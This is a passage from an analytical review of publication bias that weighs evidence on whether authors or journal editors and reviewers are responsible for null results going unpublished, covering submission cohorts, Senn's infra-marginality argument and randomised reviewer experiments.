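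Journals accepted 56% of favourable studies and 48% of unfavourable ones on first submission (p = 0.17). The gap is again in the expected direction but could be due to chance. By the cut-off date, journals had accepted about 84% of the submitted studies in each group, with some decisions still pending. The unfavourable studies took a median of 102 days longer from completion to publication. So a company that required its staff to submit null results, and to submit them again after a rejection, got them published at about the same rate as its other results. Academic researchers without such a policy may well stop after the first rejection.

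### The share of positive results among submissions

As a second argument for blaming authors, Lee and colleagues and van Lent and colleagues both say that journals receive far more positive papers than null ones, which suggests that authors are withholding the null ones. The imbalance alone does not show this, because if most studies come out positive, most submissions will too, even when authors submit everything.

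Song and colleagues provide a rough baseline. In the inception cohorts, 63% of studies had positive results, compared with 71% of manuscripts in the submission cohorts. For every 100 null studies, there were about 170 positive ones at inception and 244 at submission. Positive studies would therefore have to be about 1.4 times as likely to be submitted, which is very close to the ratio in Sydney. But the two sets of cohorts cover different fields and designs, and the figures for individual cohorts vary widely. The eight journals' 61% and JAMA's 51% are both below the 63% baseline, so by this comparison authors had withheld no null trials from those journals. Researchers who run large trials, or who aim for a prominent journal, may instead start out with a different mix of results.

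If authors submit only their best null studies, submitted null papers might also be of higher quality on average than positive ones. Reviewers and editors could then be biased against null results even if they accepted both kinds of paper at equal rates. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### Which journals, and which editors

Almost all of these cohorts come from prominent journals. The three journals in Lee and colleagues' study accept 5% to 10% of the original research they receive, and JAMA's editors reject at least half of all submissions without review. A null trial that seems worth sending to such a journal probably tests a widely used treatment, so its result matters whichever way it comes out. A small null study sent to a minor specialty journal lacks this advantage. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that bias might mostly affect small studies. If it does, the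 journals they studied were poorly suited to detecting it.

The journals also chose to take part. Van Lent and colleagues asked six major general medical journals for access, and only the *BMJ* agreed. Its publisher also owned five of the seven specialty journals. Editors who open their files to researchers studying publication bias may be those who are already confident in their conduct or have a policy of judging papers regardless of results.

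Researchers collected data on the cohorts at JAMA and the three general journals while editors were making their decisions, so the editors may have known they were being watched. Rennie, one of the researchers at JAMA, was also an editor there. An editor in that position could unintentionally give null papers a little more benefit of the doubt. The same problem affects the JAMA meetings that Dickersin and colleagues studied in 2003. Editors there seldom cited a positive or negative result as a reason for or against a paper, but they had received a written description of the project beforehand. Nearly all the manuscripts at those meetings had already been reviewed, so the discussions provide no evidence about desk rejections.

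Van Lent and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying decisions that editors had already made. If editors' awareness of being studied had hidden a strong preference for positive results in the earlier cohorts, that preference should have appeared in van Lent's data, but it did not. This cohort is more convincing on this point than the earlier ones, though it can't correct for the journals that declined to take part.

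### A conference that favoured positive results

Selection by people other than the authors sometimes depends on results. Callaham, Wears and colleagues (1998), in *Positive-Outcome Bias and Other Limitations in the Outcome of Research Abstracts*, followed all 492 abstracts submitted to the main American research meeting in emergency medicine in 1991, of which the organisers accepted 179. Positive results roughly doubled the odds of acceptance (odds ratio 1.99, confidence interval 1.07 to 3.84), about as much as a subjective rating of originality did. Scientific quality did not predict acceptance. Positive results were already over-represented among the submissions, and the organisers' choices increased the imbalance.

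This is a clear counterexample to the idea that only authors select on results, but it does not transfer easily to journals. An abstract is only a few hundred words long, and half of those submitted did not mention whether anyone was blinded to the treatment, while a quarter did not mention randomisation. People choosing among such abstracts have little to judge besides the topic and the result, whereas a journal's reviewers can read the full methods. The effect may also have been weaker than it looks, since the interval begins only just above 1.

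Even so, rejection from a meeting can affect whether a study is later published in a journal. Accepted abstracts had about two and a half times the odds of journal publication that rejected ones had. Some of this difference will reflect the better prospects of the studies that organisers chose, but rejection may also persuade authors to drop a study. The conference cohorts that Song and colleagues pooled cannot capture this loss, because they include only studies already accepted for presentation.

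### Larger files, different questions

Recent collections of submission records are far bigger than any of these cohorts, but researchers have used them to study other kinds of bias. *Gender and geographical bias in the editorial decision-making process of biomedical journals* (Gayet-Ageron, Ben Messaoud and colleagues, 2024) analysed 6,213 peer-reviewed manuscripts from 19 journals of the *BMJ*'s publisher to test whether acceptance depended on the authors' gender and country. *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes* (LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues), presented at a 2025 congress on peer review, used records of 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. The characteristics it lists include topic, team size, institutional prestige and reviewers' scores, but not whether the result was positive or null.

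To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 22% and 20%, a cohort would need about 6,500 papers in each group, several times as many as all the medical submission cohorts described here combined. The papers' results would have to be classified first, which is too much work to do by hand. Gayet-Ageron and colleagues used machine learning to extract details from their manuscripts, and its output agreed well with human readers on sample size but poorly on study design.

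## The dispute over what equal acceptance rates show

A journal that accepts positive and null papers at nearly the same rate, as van Lent's eight journals did overall, looks impartial. The doctor and science writer Ben Goldacre interpreted the earlier submission cohorts this way in his book *Bad Pharma* (2012). He concluded that authors withhold null results and that journals seem blameless. The statistician Stephen Senn objected that the cohorts could not show this, and an exchange followed in the journal *F1000Research*.

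### Senn's objection

Senn (2012), in *Misunderstanding publication bias*, pointed out that equal acceptance rates rule out editorial selection only if authors choose which studies to submit based on quality, regardless of results, and if positive and null studies are equally good to begin with. The positive and null papers that reach the journal are then comparable, so any editorial preference between them will appear as a difference in acceptance rates.

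Senn thought authors were more likely to ask whether a paper's chance of acceptance justified the effort of submitting it. For an imaginary journal that prefers positive results, Senn drew two curves showing the chance of acceptance against a paper's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both curves rise with quality, but the curve for null papers is always lower. If authors submit everything above a fixed level of quality, a paper exactly at the level Senn drew has a 27% chance of acceptance if it is positive and about 5% if it is null. If authors instead submit whatever has at least a 20% chance, a positive paper needs a quality of about 46 and a null paper about 66. The journal is equally biased in both cases, but in the second the submitted null papers are better, which can hide the bias if only acceptance rates are compared.

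In *Bad Pharma?*, a 2013 guest post on a philosophy of statistics blog, Senn compared equal acceptance rates to equal promotion rates at work. If women who apply for promotion succeed as often as men but are much better qualified on average, their equal success is evidence of bias against them.

Senn cited the first of the two orthopaedic cohorts as evidence. Lynch and colleagues had found no significant difference in acceptance between positive and null papers (p = 0.41), but the null papers were of higher quality (p = 0.003). One would expect this if authors submitted only their best null studies. However, van Lent and colleagues note that Lynch's quality scores were unrelated to publication. If editors did not reward what the scores measured, the null papers' higher scores gave them no advantage, and equal acceptance was not a sign of bias. But a bias against the better null papers would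 also have weakened the link between quality and publication, so this cohort doesn't settle the dispute.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Iain Chalmers and Kay Dickersin, who had both studied unreported trials for decades, replied in January 2013 with *Biased under-reporting of research reflects biased under-submission more than biased editorial rejection*. They conceded that editors might contribute to the problem and that the cohorts could not confidently rule this out. But they held that authors were the main cause, citing the surveys in which investigators rarely blamed a rejection for a study going unpublished. They added that even researchers who had presented a study at a conference were less likely to submit it for full publication if its results were not significant.

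Part of Chalmers and Dickersin's reply is moral. They considered researchers and sponsors more to blame than editors for betraying patients, who take part in trials so that others can learn from the results. That argument holds even if Senn is right about editors, since an author who correctly expects a rejection can still owe it to the patients to submit the paper. But we can't use an argument about blame to work out how many null papers journals would publish if authors submitted them.

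The two sides also disagreed about quality. Senn had suggested that better studies are more likely to come out positive. Chalmers and Dickersin cited research on how a trial's design affects its results. Trials that lack blinding, or that fail to conceal which treatment the next patient will get, tend to exaggerate effects. Both sides could be right, because quality includes both a large sample, which helps a trial detect a real effect, and blinding, which helps it avoid a spurious one. But if weak designs do produce extra positive results, this helps Senn's case, because the null papers that reach journals would then have better designs on average than the positive ones. A journal that accepted both kinds at the same rate would be holding null papers to a higher standard.

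Senn answered within three weeks. In *Authors are also reviewers* (2013), Senn complained that Chalmers and Dickersin had largely cited the research whose validity was in dispute, and set out the author's decision as a formula. Let P be the chance that a journal accepts the paper, R the reward to the author if it does, and C the cost of submitting. Submission is worthwhile when

P × R > C, or equivalently P > C / R

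If the ratio of effort to reward is the same for null and positive papers, authors require the same minimum chance of acceptance before submitting either. At a journal biased against null results, a null paper must be better than a positive one to reach that minimum. If publishing a null result also brings less reward, the minimum is higher for null papers.

Senn compared the mistake to one that a reader might make about a trial of painkillers in more than 18,000 patients with osteoarthritis. Patients who took low-dose aspirin had more heart attacks and strokes than those who did not. Aspirin helps prevent both, but these patients took it because they were already at higher risk. Similarly, authors' expectations of rejection affect which papers they submit, and therefore which rejections a cohort study can count.

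According to the rejoinder, Senn's most important argument was that authors and reviewers are mostly the same people, so a researcher who suppresses null results as an author but judges them fairly as a reviewer would need the split personality of Jekyll and Hyde. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because an author has to spend weeks writing up a null study, while a reviewer receives the finished paper. Someone who lacks the time to write up a dull result may still recommend publishing a colleague's. Editors also reject some papers without sending them to reviewers.

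### Equal rates from a biased journal

An invented example shows how equal acceptance rates can mislead. Researchers finish 60 positive and 60 null studies, and half of each group is high quality and half medium quality. The journal accepts 40% of high-quality positive papers and 20% of medium-quality ones. For null papers, the rates are 30% and 10%. Authors know these rates and submit a paper only if its chance of acceptance is at least 15%.

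All 60 positive studies clear that bar, and the journal publishes 18 of them (12 of high quality and 6 of medium quality). Only the 30 high-quality null studies clear it, and the journal publishes 9, so it accepts 30% of each kind. Dividing the gap by stages would attribute all of it to authors, because positive studies are twice as likely to be submitted but no more likely to be accepted once submitted.

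Yet the journal's bias caused the whole gap. If the journal treated null papers like positive ones and authors knew it, they would submit all 60 null papers and the journal would publish 18. If a rule instead forced authors to submit everything but the journal stayed biased, the journal would accept 12 null papers, 9 of high quality and 3 of medium quality. The rule would recover only three of the nine missing papers, but the acceptance rate for null papers would fall to 20%, which would expose the bias.

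A fair journal can produce the same figures. Suppose it accepts 40% of high-quality papers and 20% of medium-quality ones whatever the result, and authors lose interest in half of their null studies regardless of quality. They submit 15 null papers of each quality, and the journal publishes 6 of the high-quality ones and 3 of the medium-quality ones. The journal again receives 60 positive and 30 null papers, accepts 30% of each, and publishes 18 positive and 9 null papers. This time the authors caused the whole gap. The two situations differ only in the quality of the null papers submitted.

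Now suppose the journal is fair, but authors wrongly believe that it accepts 30% of high-quality null papers and 10% of medium-quality ones. They hold back the medium-quality papers, and the journal accepts 12 of the 30 it receives, or 40%. Someone who compares acceptance rates would think the journal favours null results.

The table shows these three situations and two others. In every row, authors submit all 60 positive papers and the journal publishes 18, or 30%.

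| Journal and authors | Null papers submitted | Acceptance rate for null papers | Null papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal biased against null papers, authors know it | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Fair journal, authors lose interest in half their null studies | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Fair journal, authors wrongly expect bias | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Journal biased only against medium-quality null papers (accepts 5%), authors know it | 30 | 40% | 12 |
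| Journal prefers null papers (accepts 50% and 30%), authors submit everything | 60 | 40% | 24 |

### Average and marginal papers

An acceptance rate is an average over the papers that authors chose to submit. Authors' decisions depend on the marginal paper, the one that is only just worth submitting or only just not. At the biased journal, the medium-quality null papers have a 10% chance of acceptance, which is just too low to make them worth submitting. Because nobody submits them, they don't affect the average.

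Statisticians who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example from police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. Officers apply the same rule to everyone, but the lower success rate suggests that they search black drivers on weaker grounds.

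For submissions, the author takes the place of the officer and acceptance counts as success. If journals accept null papers at an unusually high rate, a natural explanation is that authors are too pessimistic and withhold null papers that would have had a good chance. Another is that journals prefer null results. Senn's formula suggests a third, that authors gain less from publishing null papers and so submit them only when the chance of acceptance is higher. Suppose that submitting takes an author 15 hours, and that publishing a positive paper is worth 100 hours of work to them but publishing a null one only 60. Submitting is then worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 15% for a positive paper and 25% for a null one. Even at a fair journal, authors who know their chances exactly would withhold the medium-quality null papers, and the journal would accept 40% of the rest.

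Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that if a group gets favourable decisions less often, but those decisions succeed more often, the decision-maker must be applying a stricter threshold to that group. This test can be applied to submission and acceptance rates together. If authors submit a smaller share of their null studies than of their positive ones, but journals accept a larger share of the null studies submitted, the authors are requiring a better chance of acceptance for null studies. The test would not point to authors in the last row of the table, where they submit everything.

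The proof assumes that as the chance of acceptance rises, the share of null studies among those with that chance only rises or only falls. This assumption fails at the journal that is biased only against medium-quality null papers. All the studies with a 5% chance there are null, none of those with a 20% chance are, and half of those with a 40% chance are. Authors apply the same 15% minimum to both kinds of study, but the test would wrongly indicate that they are stricter with null ones. Real null studies might well violate the assumption in this way, because a large null trial can settle a question while readers may learn almost nothing from a small one. Gaebler and Goel found the assumption approximately true in data on loans, bar exams, bail and police searches, but they did not examine research papers.

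In the Sydney cohort, null studies had lower submission and acceptance rates, so the test is inconclusive. Researchers also know both rates for the survey experiments from one grant programme.

### What adjusting for quality can settle

The biased journal in the example accepts 40% of high-quality positive papers and 30% of high-quality null papers, so comparing only high-quality papers would reveal the bias. Researchers who adjust for quality are trying to make that comparison, which makes an adjusted estimate at least a partial answer to Senn.

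If the null papers that journals receive are better than the positive ones, and journals discount them, adjusting for quality should increase the apparent advantage of positive results. At JAMA, the adjustment by Olson and colleagues instead lowered the odds ratio for positive papers from about 1.45 to 1.30. In the data from eight journals, the ratio went from 1.03 to 1.00. Van Lent and colleagues considered Senn's objection directly. They had not scored the quality of the trials, but the positive and null papers did not differ in sample size or in how many were multicentre trials, and both features clearly improved a paper's chances of acceptance. Neither result fits a large bias masked by better null papers, at least if those measures capture what editors value.

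Lee and colleagues' adjusted estimate for the three general journals did not allow for the quality score, which they gave to only 123 of their 1,107 manuscripts. The estimate, an odds ratio of 0.83 for the acceptance of significant results, allowed for study design, type of analysis, sample size, funding and the author's country. Nobody knows whether the null papers scored higher on quality. If they scored 0.2 points higher on average, on the scale from 0 to 2, Lee and colleagues' figures imply that this would have almost doubled their odds of acceptance. Allowing for that difference would turn the 0.83 into roughly 1.6, a substantial preference for significant results.

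Authors and editors also consider qualities that no checklist records, such as whether the question matters and whether the paper is clearly written. Authors will use these to decide which null studies are worth submitting, so submitted null papers could be better in ways that adjustment misses.

Comparing acceptance rates can miss editorial bias even with a perfect adjustment for quality. If a journal treats excellent null papers fairly but ordinary ones harshly, and authors know this, they will submit only the excellent ones. An adjusted comparison of the submitted papers would then find no bias. Senn's central question was what would happen to the withheld studies if authors submitted them, and a submission cohort contains no data on those studies. Senn added that drug regulators don't let companies ignore missing data in this way.

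GlaxoSmithKline's submissions provide better evidence because the company's policy was to submit nearly everything, so staff could not hold back weak studies just because the results were unfavourable. Acceptance rates differed modestly on first submission and were equal in the end, which suggests that journals had no strong bias against null drug trials. But staff could still choose where to send each paper. If they sent unfavourable results to less selective journals, the equal rates could still conceal such a bias.

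### Where a paper is lost and why

In principle, it is possible to check at what stage a null paper was lost, since its authors either submitted it or did not. The cause of the loss is whatever would have had to be different for the paper to appear. Chalmers and Dickersin's evidence is mostly about the stage, on which it is strong, while Senn's argument is about the cause. It can therefore be true both that most unpublished studies were never submitted and that editors' preferences are a major reason they remain unpublished.

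Investigators' stated reasons for not publishing do not separate the causes well. Song, Loke and Hooper counted lack of time and fear of rejection as separate reasons, but in Senn's formula an author weighs the two together. The more an author's time is worth, the higher a paper's chance of acceptance must be for the author to submit it.

The publisher Springer Nature reports in *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* (2025) that 82% of 11,069 surveyed researchers agreed that journals were less likely to accept null results. The survey also asked about concerns over publishing among 1,489 researchers who had null results and thought them important to share, but had not tried to do so. Of these, 69% chose the low chance of acceptance, 52% did not know which journal to approach, 35% expected fewer citations, 32% saw no incentive, and 20% thought it would take too much time.

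Expected rejection is far more prominent in the Springer Nature survey than in the medical surveys, probably in part because the questions differed. The medical surveys mostly asked why particular studies had gone unpublished, whereas Springer Nature asked people who already valued null results to choose their concerns from a list. People may tick a concern that had little to do with what they did. Still, the answers suggest that authors' decisions depend partly on what they think journals want.

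The survey offers only weak evidence on whether authors are right to be pessimistic. Of the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based mostly or entirely on null results, 58% said that a journal had accepted the most recent one. This figure is hard to interpret because the survey has no matching figure for positive papers, and these authors had presumably submitted their more promising null results. Of the 777 respondents whose papers were rejected, 93% believed that the null results had played a part, but authors rarely know why an editor rejected their paper.

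In the invented journals, the right remedy depends on why papers are missing. If the journal is biased and authors know it, fair treatment would recover all nine missing papers, while compulsory submission would recover only three. If authors have lost interest, compulsory submission would recover all nine, and changing the journal would recover none. If authors wrongly expect bias, convincing them that the journal is fair would recover all six. If null papers bring their authors too little reward, employers and funders would have to value them more. To learn whether journals treat null results unfairly, researchers need pairs of papers that differ only in their results, which ordinary submissions almost never provide.

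## Experiments that give reviewers the same study with different results

Researchers can take a real or invented study and write two versions of it, one in which the treatment works and one in which it makes no difference. Both versions have the same question, methods and sample size. The researchers then randomly assign each reviewer one version.

Senn's objection to the submission cohorts does not apply here, because no author has chosen which papers to send and both versions describe the same study. Random assignment also makes the two groups of reviewers equally strict and expert on average. If one group recommends publication more often than chance can explain, the difference in results must be the reason.

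The experiments are narrower in scope than the cohort studies. They measure how reviewers respond to a result, usually in a single manuscript, but a journal's decision also depends on its editors. Preferring the positive version can also be reasonable. A reviewer who was confident that the treatment works may take a null result as a sign that something went wrong, even if the paper describes no problems.

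### Reviewers and planted errors

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent versions of the same manuscript to 75 reviewers in the behavioural sciences, 67 of whom completed a review. The manuscript tested whether rewarding people for an activity makes them less interested in it for its own sake. Some reviewers read results that supported this hypothesis, some read results that contradicted it, and others read mixed results or none at all. Reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when its results supported the hypothesis, and they even rated its methods more highly, although these were the same in every version. Mahoney had also planted a contradiction in the text. About 71% of those who read the negative results pointed it out, compared with 31% of those who read the positive results.

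Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, regards this experiment as an important precursor but not a precise measurement. Only about 13 reviewers read each of the five versions, and those who read the same version often disagreed, so a few lenient reviewers in one group could have produced the gap. Psychologists were also divided over the hypothesis at the time, and some would have welcomed evidence against it.

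Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues ran a larger and simpler experiment in 2008 and 2009, published in 2010. They invented a randomised trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spinal surgery. Every patient received a dose before the operation, and half also received antibiotics for another 24 hours. In the positive version of the study one regimen had an advantage, and in the other version neither clearly did better. Surgeons were still debating which regimen to use, so a finding of no difference would also have been useful, because it would have shown that the extra day of antibiotics was unnecessary.

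The team randomly assigned 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals to one version or the other, and 210 returned a review. Science News' *Journal bias* reported that Leopold presented separate rates for each journal at a peer review congress before the paper came out.

| Measure | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
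| *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |
| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Overall, reviewers were 1.22 times as likely to recommend the positive version as the no-difference version. The same figures mean that they advised against the no-difference version about seven times as often as the positive one (20% against 2.7%). The gap at *Clinical Orthopaedics* was not statistically significant on its own, so most of the evidence for a difference in recommendations comes from the other journal.

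The scores for the methods are harder to defend than the recommendations. A reviewer might think that a trial that found no difference deserves less space in a journal, but the two methods sections were identical. A dislike of the result seems to have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else. Science News also describes an older Scandinavian experiment in which a paper's language had a similar effect. Reviewers rated the paper more highly and missed more of its planted errors when they read it in English than when they read it in their own language.

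Reviewers of both versions missed most of the errors, which is normal. Boudreau describes a similar test at the *BMJ* in which reviewers mentioned only about two of eight errors, and adds that such counts cover only the errors reviewers wrote down. Reviewers who noticed an error in a paper they liked may not have mentioned it, and those who had already decided against a paper may have looked for reasons to reject it. The higher count for the no-difference version therefore does not necessarily mean that its reviewers read more closely, though its authors would still have received a longer list of faults.

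This matters for the evidence from journals' own files. Editors at JAMA seldom gave a null result as a reason for rejecting a paper, but if they were like Emerson's reviewers, they could have criticized the methods because they disliked the result. It also makes adjusting for quality harder, because people who have read a paper's results before scoring its quality may give null papers lower scores. Adjusting for those scores would then hide some of the bias.

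The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript during the year, and they could opt out, but they did not know which manuscript it was. The warning more likely made them fairer, so it does not explain the gap. A bigger limitation is that everyone read the same invented trial. Reviewers' preferences could be stronger or weaker for other subjects and for less polished papers.

### A smaller preference at a psychology conference

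Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, ran a similar test at a 2015 conference they had organised. They added an invented abstract to the real ones awaiting review. Its four versions differed in whether the main result was significant and whether the study was original or a replication.

The blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the 127 reviewers scored the significant version about one point higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.039). With a p-value that close to the threshold, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two points. Originality made no difference. Elson, Huff and Utz thought the preference for significant results was too small to have noticeably changed which abstracts the conference accepted.

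Reviewers had at most 300 words to judge, which should have made the result more prominent than in a full paper. But the division that ran the conference was unusually committed to open science and had invited Neuroskeptic, a frequent critic of publication bias, to give the main lecture. Its reviewers may have been fairer to null results than most. The emergency medicine meeting that Callaham and colleagues studied had no such reputation, and a positive result there roughly doubled an abstract's odds of acceptance.

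Neuroskeptic notes that the few earlier experiments of this type generally found larger effects. Publication bias can also affect experiments on publication bias, and a small one that found no bias among reviewers in the 1970s or 1980s might have struggled to get published. Elson, Huff and Utz registered their experiment in advance, which gives some reason to trust their modest estimate over the older, larger ones.

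### What economists expect to happen to null results

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) used short descriptions of studies instead of manuscripts so that they could test several studies at once. They invited 14,087 economists from 200 leading institutions, and 480 took part. Each read four of five descriptions. One described a study that gave $8,000 to randomly chosen low-income students to see whether more would complete a degree. Half of the economists read that the money raised the completion rate, which was 17% without it, by 6.6 percentage points, and half read that it raised the rate by 1.1 points. Both versions gave the same sample size and the same standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, but only the larger estimate was statistically significant.

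The economists then estimated the chance that a named journal would publish the study if its authors submitted it there. Their estimates were 14.1 percentage points lower for null results (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2), at roughly 42% instead of 56%. Naming PhD students instead of professors as the researchers lowered the estimate for a significant study by only about five points. The economists also rated the null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower on quality and 0.33 lower on importance.

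Respondents might have guessed what the experiment was about and answered accordingly. To make that harder, Chopra and colleagues also varied the researchers' seniority and university, so that respondents might suspect a study of discrimination instead. The penalty was also no smaller in the first description each person read (16.2 points), before they could compare it with others.

Editors, highly cited economists and PhD students all penalized null results by a similar amount. Only about 15% of the respondents had ever edited a journal, so the estimate for editors is less certain than the one for the whole group, but it provides no evidence that editors are more tolerant of null results than other economists.

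The penalty depended on how the description expressed uncertainty. Some economists saw the standard error and others saw a p-value, although either can be calculated from the other once the estimate is known. Those who saw p-values penalized null results on publishability by roughly 16 points instead of 12, but the 3.7-point difference was not significant (p = 0.092). The evidence on quality was stronger. The figures imply that a null result lowered quality ratings by about 0.2 standard deviations when economists saw standard errors and by more than 0.5 when they saw p-values (p = 0.005 for the difference). Ratings of importance hardly changed. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) kept the larger penalty with p-values among their main findings when they published the work in the *Economic Journal*.

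### Reasonable inference or mistake?

Chopra and colleagues use a simple model to show how a fair-minded reader could think less of a study because of its result. Suppose an economist is 70% sure that student aid works. Half of all studies are good and give the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half are poor and give it 60% of the time. The economist reads a study and cannot tell from its description which kind it is. A good study will report a null result 34% of the time and a poor one 46% of the time, so a null result lowers the chance that the study is good from 50% to about 43%. A positive result raises it to 55%. If the economist thought aid was equally likely to work or fail, neither result would change their opinion of the study. If they were only 30% sure that aid worked, a null result would improve their opinion of the study.

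Some descriptions included an expert forecast, which makes it possible to test this. If economists were reasoning as in the model, a forecast of little or no effect should have reduced the penalty for a null result, but there was no detectable reduction. A forecast of a large effect added 6.3 points to the penalty on publishability. This also counts against a more generous explanation, that journals favour surprising results because these are the most useful to policymakers. A null result is most surprising when experts expected a large effect, but economists gave it the lowest chance of publication in that case.

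In a further experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked 95 graduate students and early-career researchers how precise the estimates were. Respondents rated the null estimates 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the standard errors were the same for both results. Chopra and colleagues conclude that at least part of the penalty comes from faulty statistical reasoning. But some respondents may have judged precision relative to the size of the estimate, and by that measure 1.1 with a standard error of 2.9 is less precise than 6.6 with the same error.

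In three of the five descriptions, the null result was also too imprecise to rule out the effect reported in the positive version. For student aid, the null estimate was 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.9, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4.6 to 6.8. The positive version reported 6.6 points. An editor could reasonably call such a null study inconclusive. But the penalty for a null result was about the same in all five descriptions, so economists do not seem to have been distinguishing inconclusive studies from those that ruled out the large effect.

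In the survey's main question, the economists predicted a journal's decision rather than making one themselves, so their answers are better evidence about authors than about editors. Authors who expect a null result to cut their chance of acceptance by a quarter, as these economists did, have less reason to submit one. The economists may have been too pessimistic about their colleagues, because they predicted that other researchers' ratings would penalize the null studies about a quarter more than their own ratings did. But they may instead have understated their own prejudice.

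### Authors, reviewers and editors asked to decide

Other surveys ask people what they would do themselves. In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald reported that 36 authors from a leading social psychology journal put the probability of submitting a study at 0.59 if its result was significant and 0.06 if it was null. This ratio of about ten is believable because Cooper and colleagues later found an even larger one when they traced what psychologists in one department had actually submitted.

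Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023), in *The role of results in deciding to publish*, compared authors, reviewers and editors directly. They surveyed people from ecology, economics, medicine and psychology about two imaginary studies, one with a p-value of 0.02 and the other 0.26. Authors estimated how likely they were to write up and submit each study, reviewers how likely they were to recommend it, and editors how likely they were to accept it.

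| Role | Respondents | Average preference for the significant study | Share with practically no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 65 | 25 points | 45% |
| Reviewers | 60 | 14 points | 60% |
| Editors | 171 | 17 points | 48% |

Authors had the largest preference, but the survey was too small to establish the order of the three groups. Muradchanian and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference. The Bayes factor was about 3 for authors against reviewers, which is modest evidence that they differ. It was 0.42 for authors against editors and 0.31 for editors against reviewers, so those comparisons slightly favoured no difference.

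The comparison between authors and reviewers deserves more weight than the one with editors, who were a separate group. Muradchanian and colleagues recruited authors and reviewers together and randomly assigned each person to one role. Authors and reviewers both preferred the significant study, as Senn would expect from his Jekyll and Hyde argument, though the preference was apparently stronger among authors.

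How much each role adds to publication bias depends on the ratio between its rates for significant and null studies, not on the gap in percentage points. If authors submit 80% of significant studies and 55% of null ones, the gap is 25 points and significant studies are 1.45 times as likely to be submitted. If editors accept 30% of significant papers and 13% of null ones, the gap is only 17 points, but significant papers are 2.3 times as likely to be accepted. At a journal that rejects most submissions, a smaller percentage-point gap among editors could therefore add as much to publication bias as a larger one among authors.

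The averages also combine groups that responded differently. The 35 respondents who said the p-value was decisive preferred the significant study by 52 points, while the 112 who said it was unimportant preferred it by only 5. Whether a null paper is accepted may therefore depend on who reviews it. If 60% of reviewers are indifferent to the result, a paper with two reviewers has a 64% chance of getting at least one who is not.

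These were statements about imaginary studies, and respondents had little information besides the p-value. Only 10% of the authors and reviewers and 14% of the editors gave usable answers. Some wrote that they had guessed the purpose. People who know they are being asked about publication bias will probably understate their own, and editors have the most reason to, because they are supposed to be impartial.

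Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020), in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, found that a null result can be an advantage when a study replicates an earlier positive one. They asked political science professors at American universities that award doctorates to judge imaginary studies. The professors favoured significant results in general, and were somewhat less willing to see replications published. But they were more favourable to a replication if it contradicted the original study, which Berinsky and colleagues call a "gotcha bias". Both the bias against replications and the gotcha bias were notably smaller than the general bias against null results.

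This seems to conflict with the economists' harsh treatment of surprising null results. One possible reason is that journals find a null result more interesting when it overturns a published finding than when it only contradicts forecasters' predictions. Elson, Huff and Utz found no preference between original studies and replications, but their experiment was small and used a single abstract.

### How biased reviewers can coexist with even acceptance rates

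Emerson's reviewers showed the wider gap at the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, whose records Okike and colleagues had analysed. Positive papers had no overall advantage there in 2004 and 2005. Among the papers with the strongest designs, which were the closest match to Emerson's invented trial, neutral results did about as well as positive ones. Yet about four years later, 98% of the journal's reviewers recommended the positive version of that trial and only 71% recommended the no-difference version.

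Low statistical power could explain much of the apparent conflict for the submission cohorts as a whole. The confidence interval for JAMA's acceptance ratio in *Publication bias in editorial decision making* easily includes the ratio of 1.22 found among Emerson's reviewers, as does the range implied by the pooled cohorts. Even if editors' decisions fully reflected the reviewers' preference, these cohorts might still have found no significant difference.

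Chance is a less convincing explanation at the orthopaedic journal. Its reviewers were 1.38 times as likely to recommend the positive version, but the ratio for acceptance, calculated from Okike's figures, was 0.93, with a rough 95% interval from 0.70 to 1.22. Something other than sampling error probably explains why the acceptance rates didn't show the reviewers' preference.

Editors are one possible explanation. Most reviewers recommended even the no-difference version, but the journal accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, so a reviewer's approval was far from enough. If two reviewers judged each paper independently and the editor accepted only papers that both recommended, the positive version would have a 96% chance of acceptance at Emerson's rates and the no-difference version 50%. If one recommendation were enough, the chances would be almost 100% and 92%. An editor who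 discounted complaints about a null result could eliminate the difference entirely. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that reviewers favoured significant results while editors were more likely to desk-reject marginally significant ones. *September 2023 Updates* (Clancy, 2023) describes the two tendencies as mostly cancelling out. However, desk rejections cannot explain the even rates at van Lent's eight journals, because editors there rejected positive and null papers at the same rate before review.

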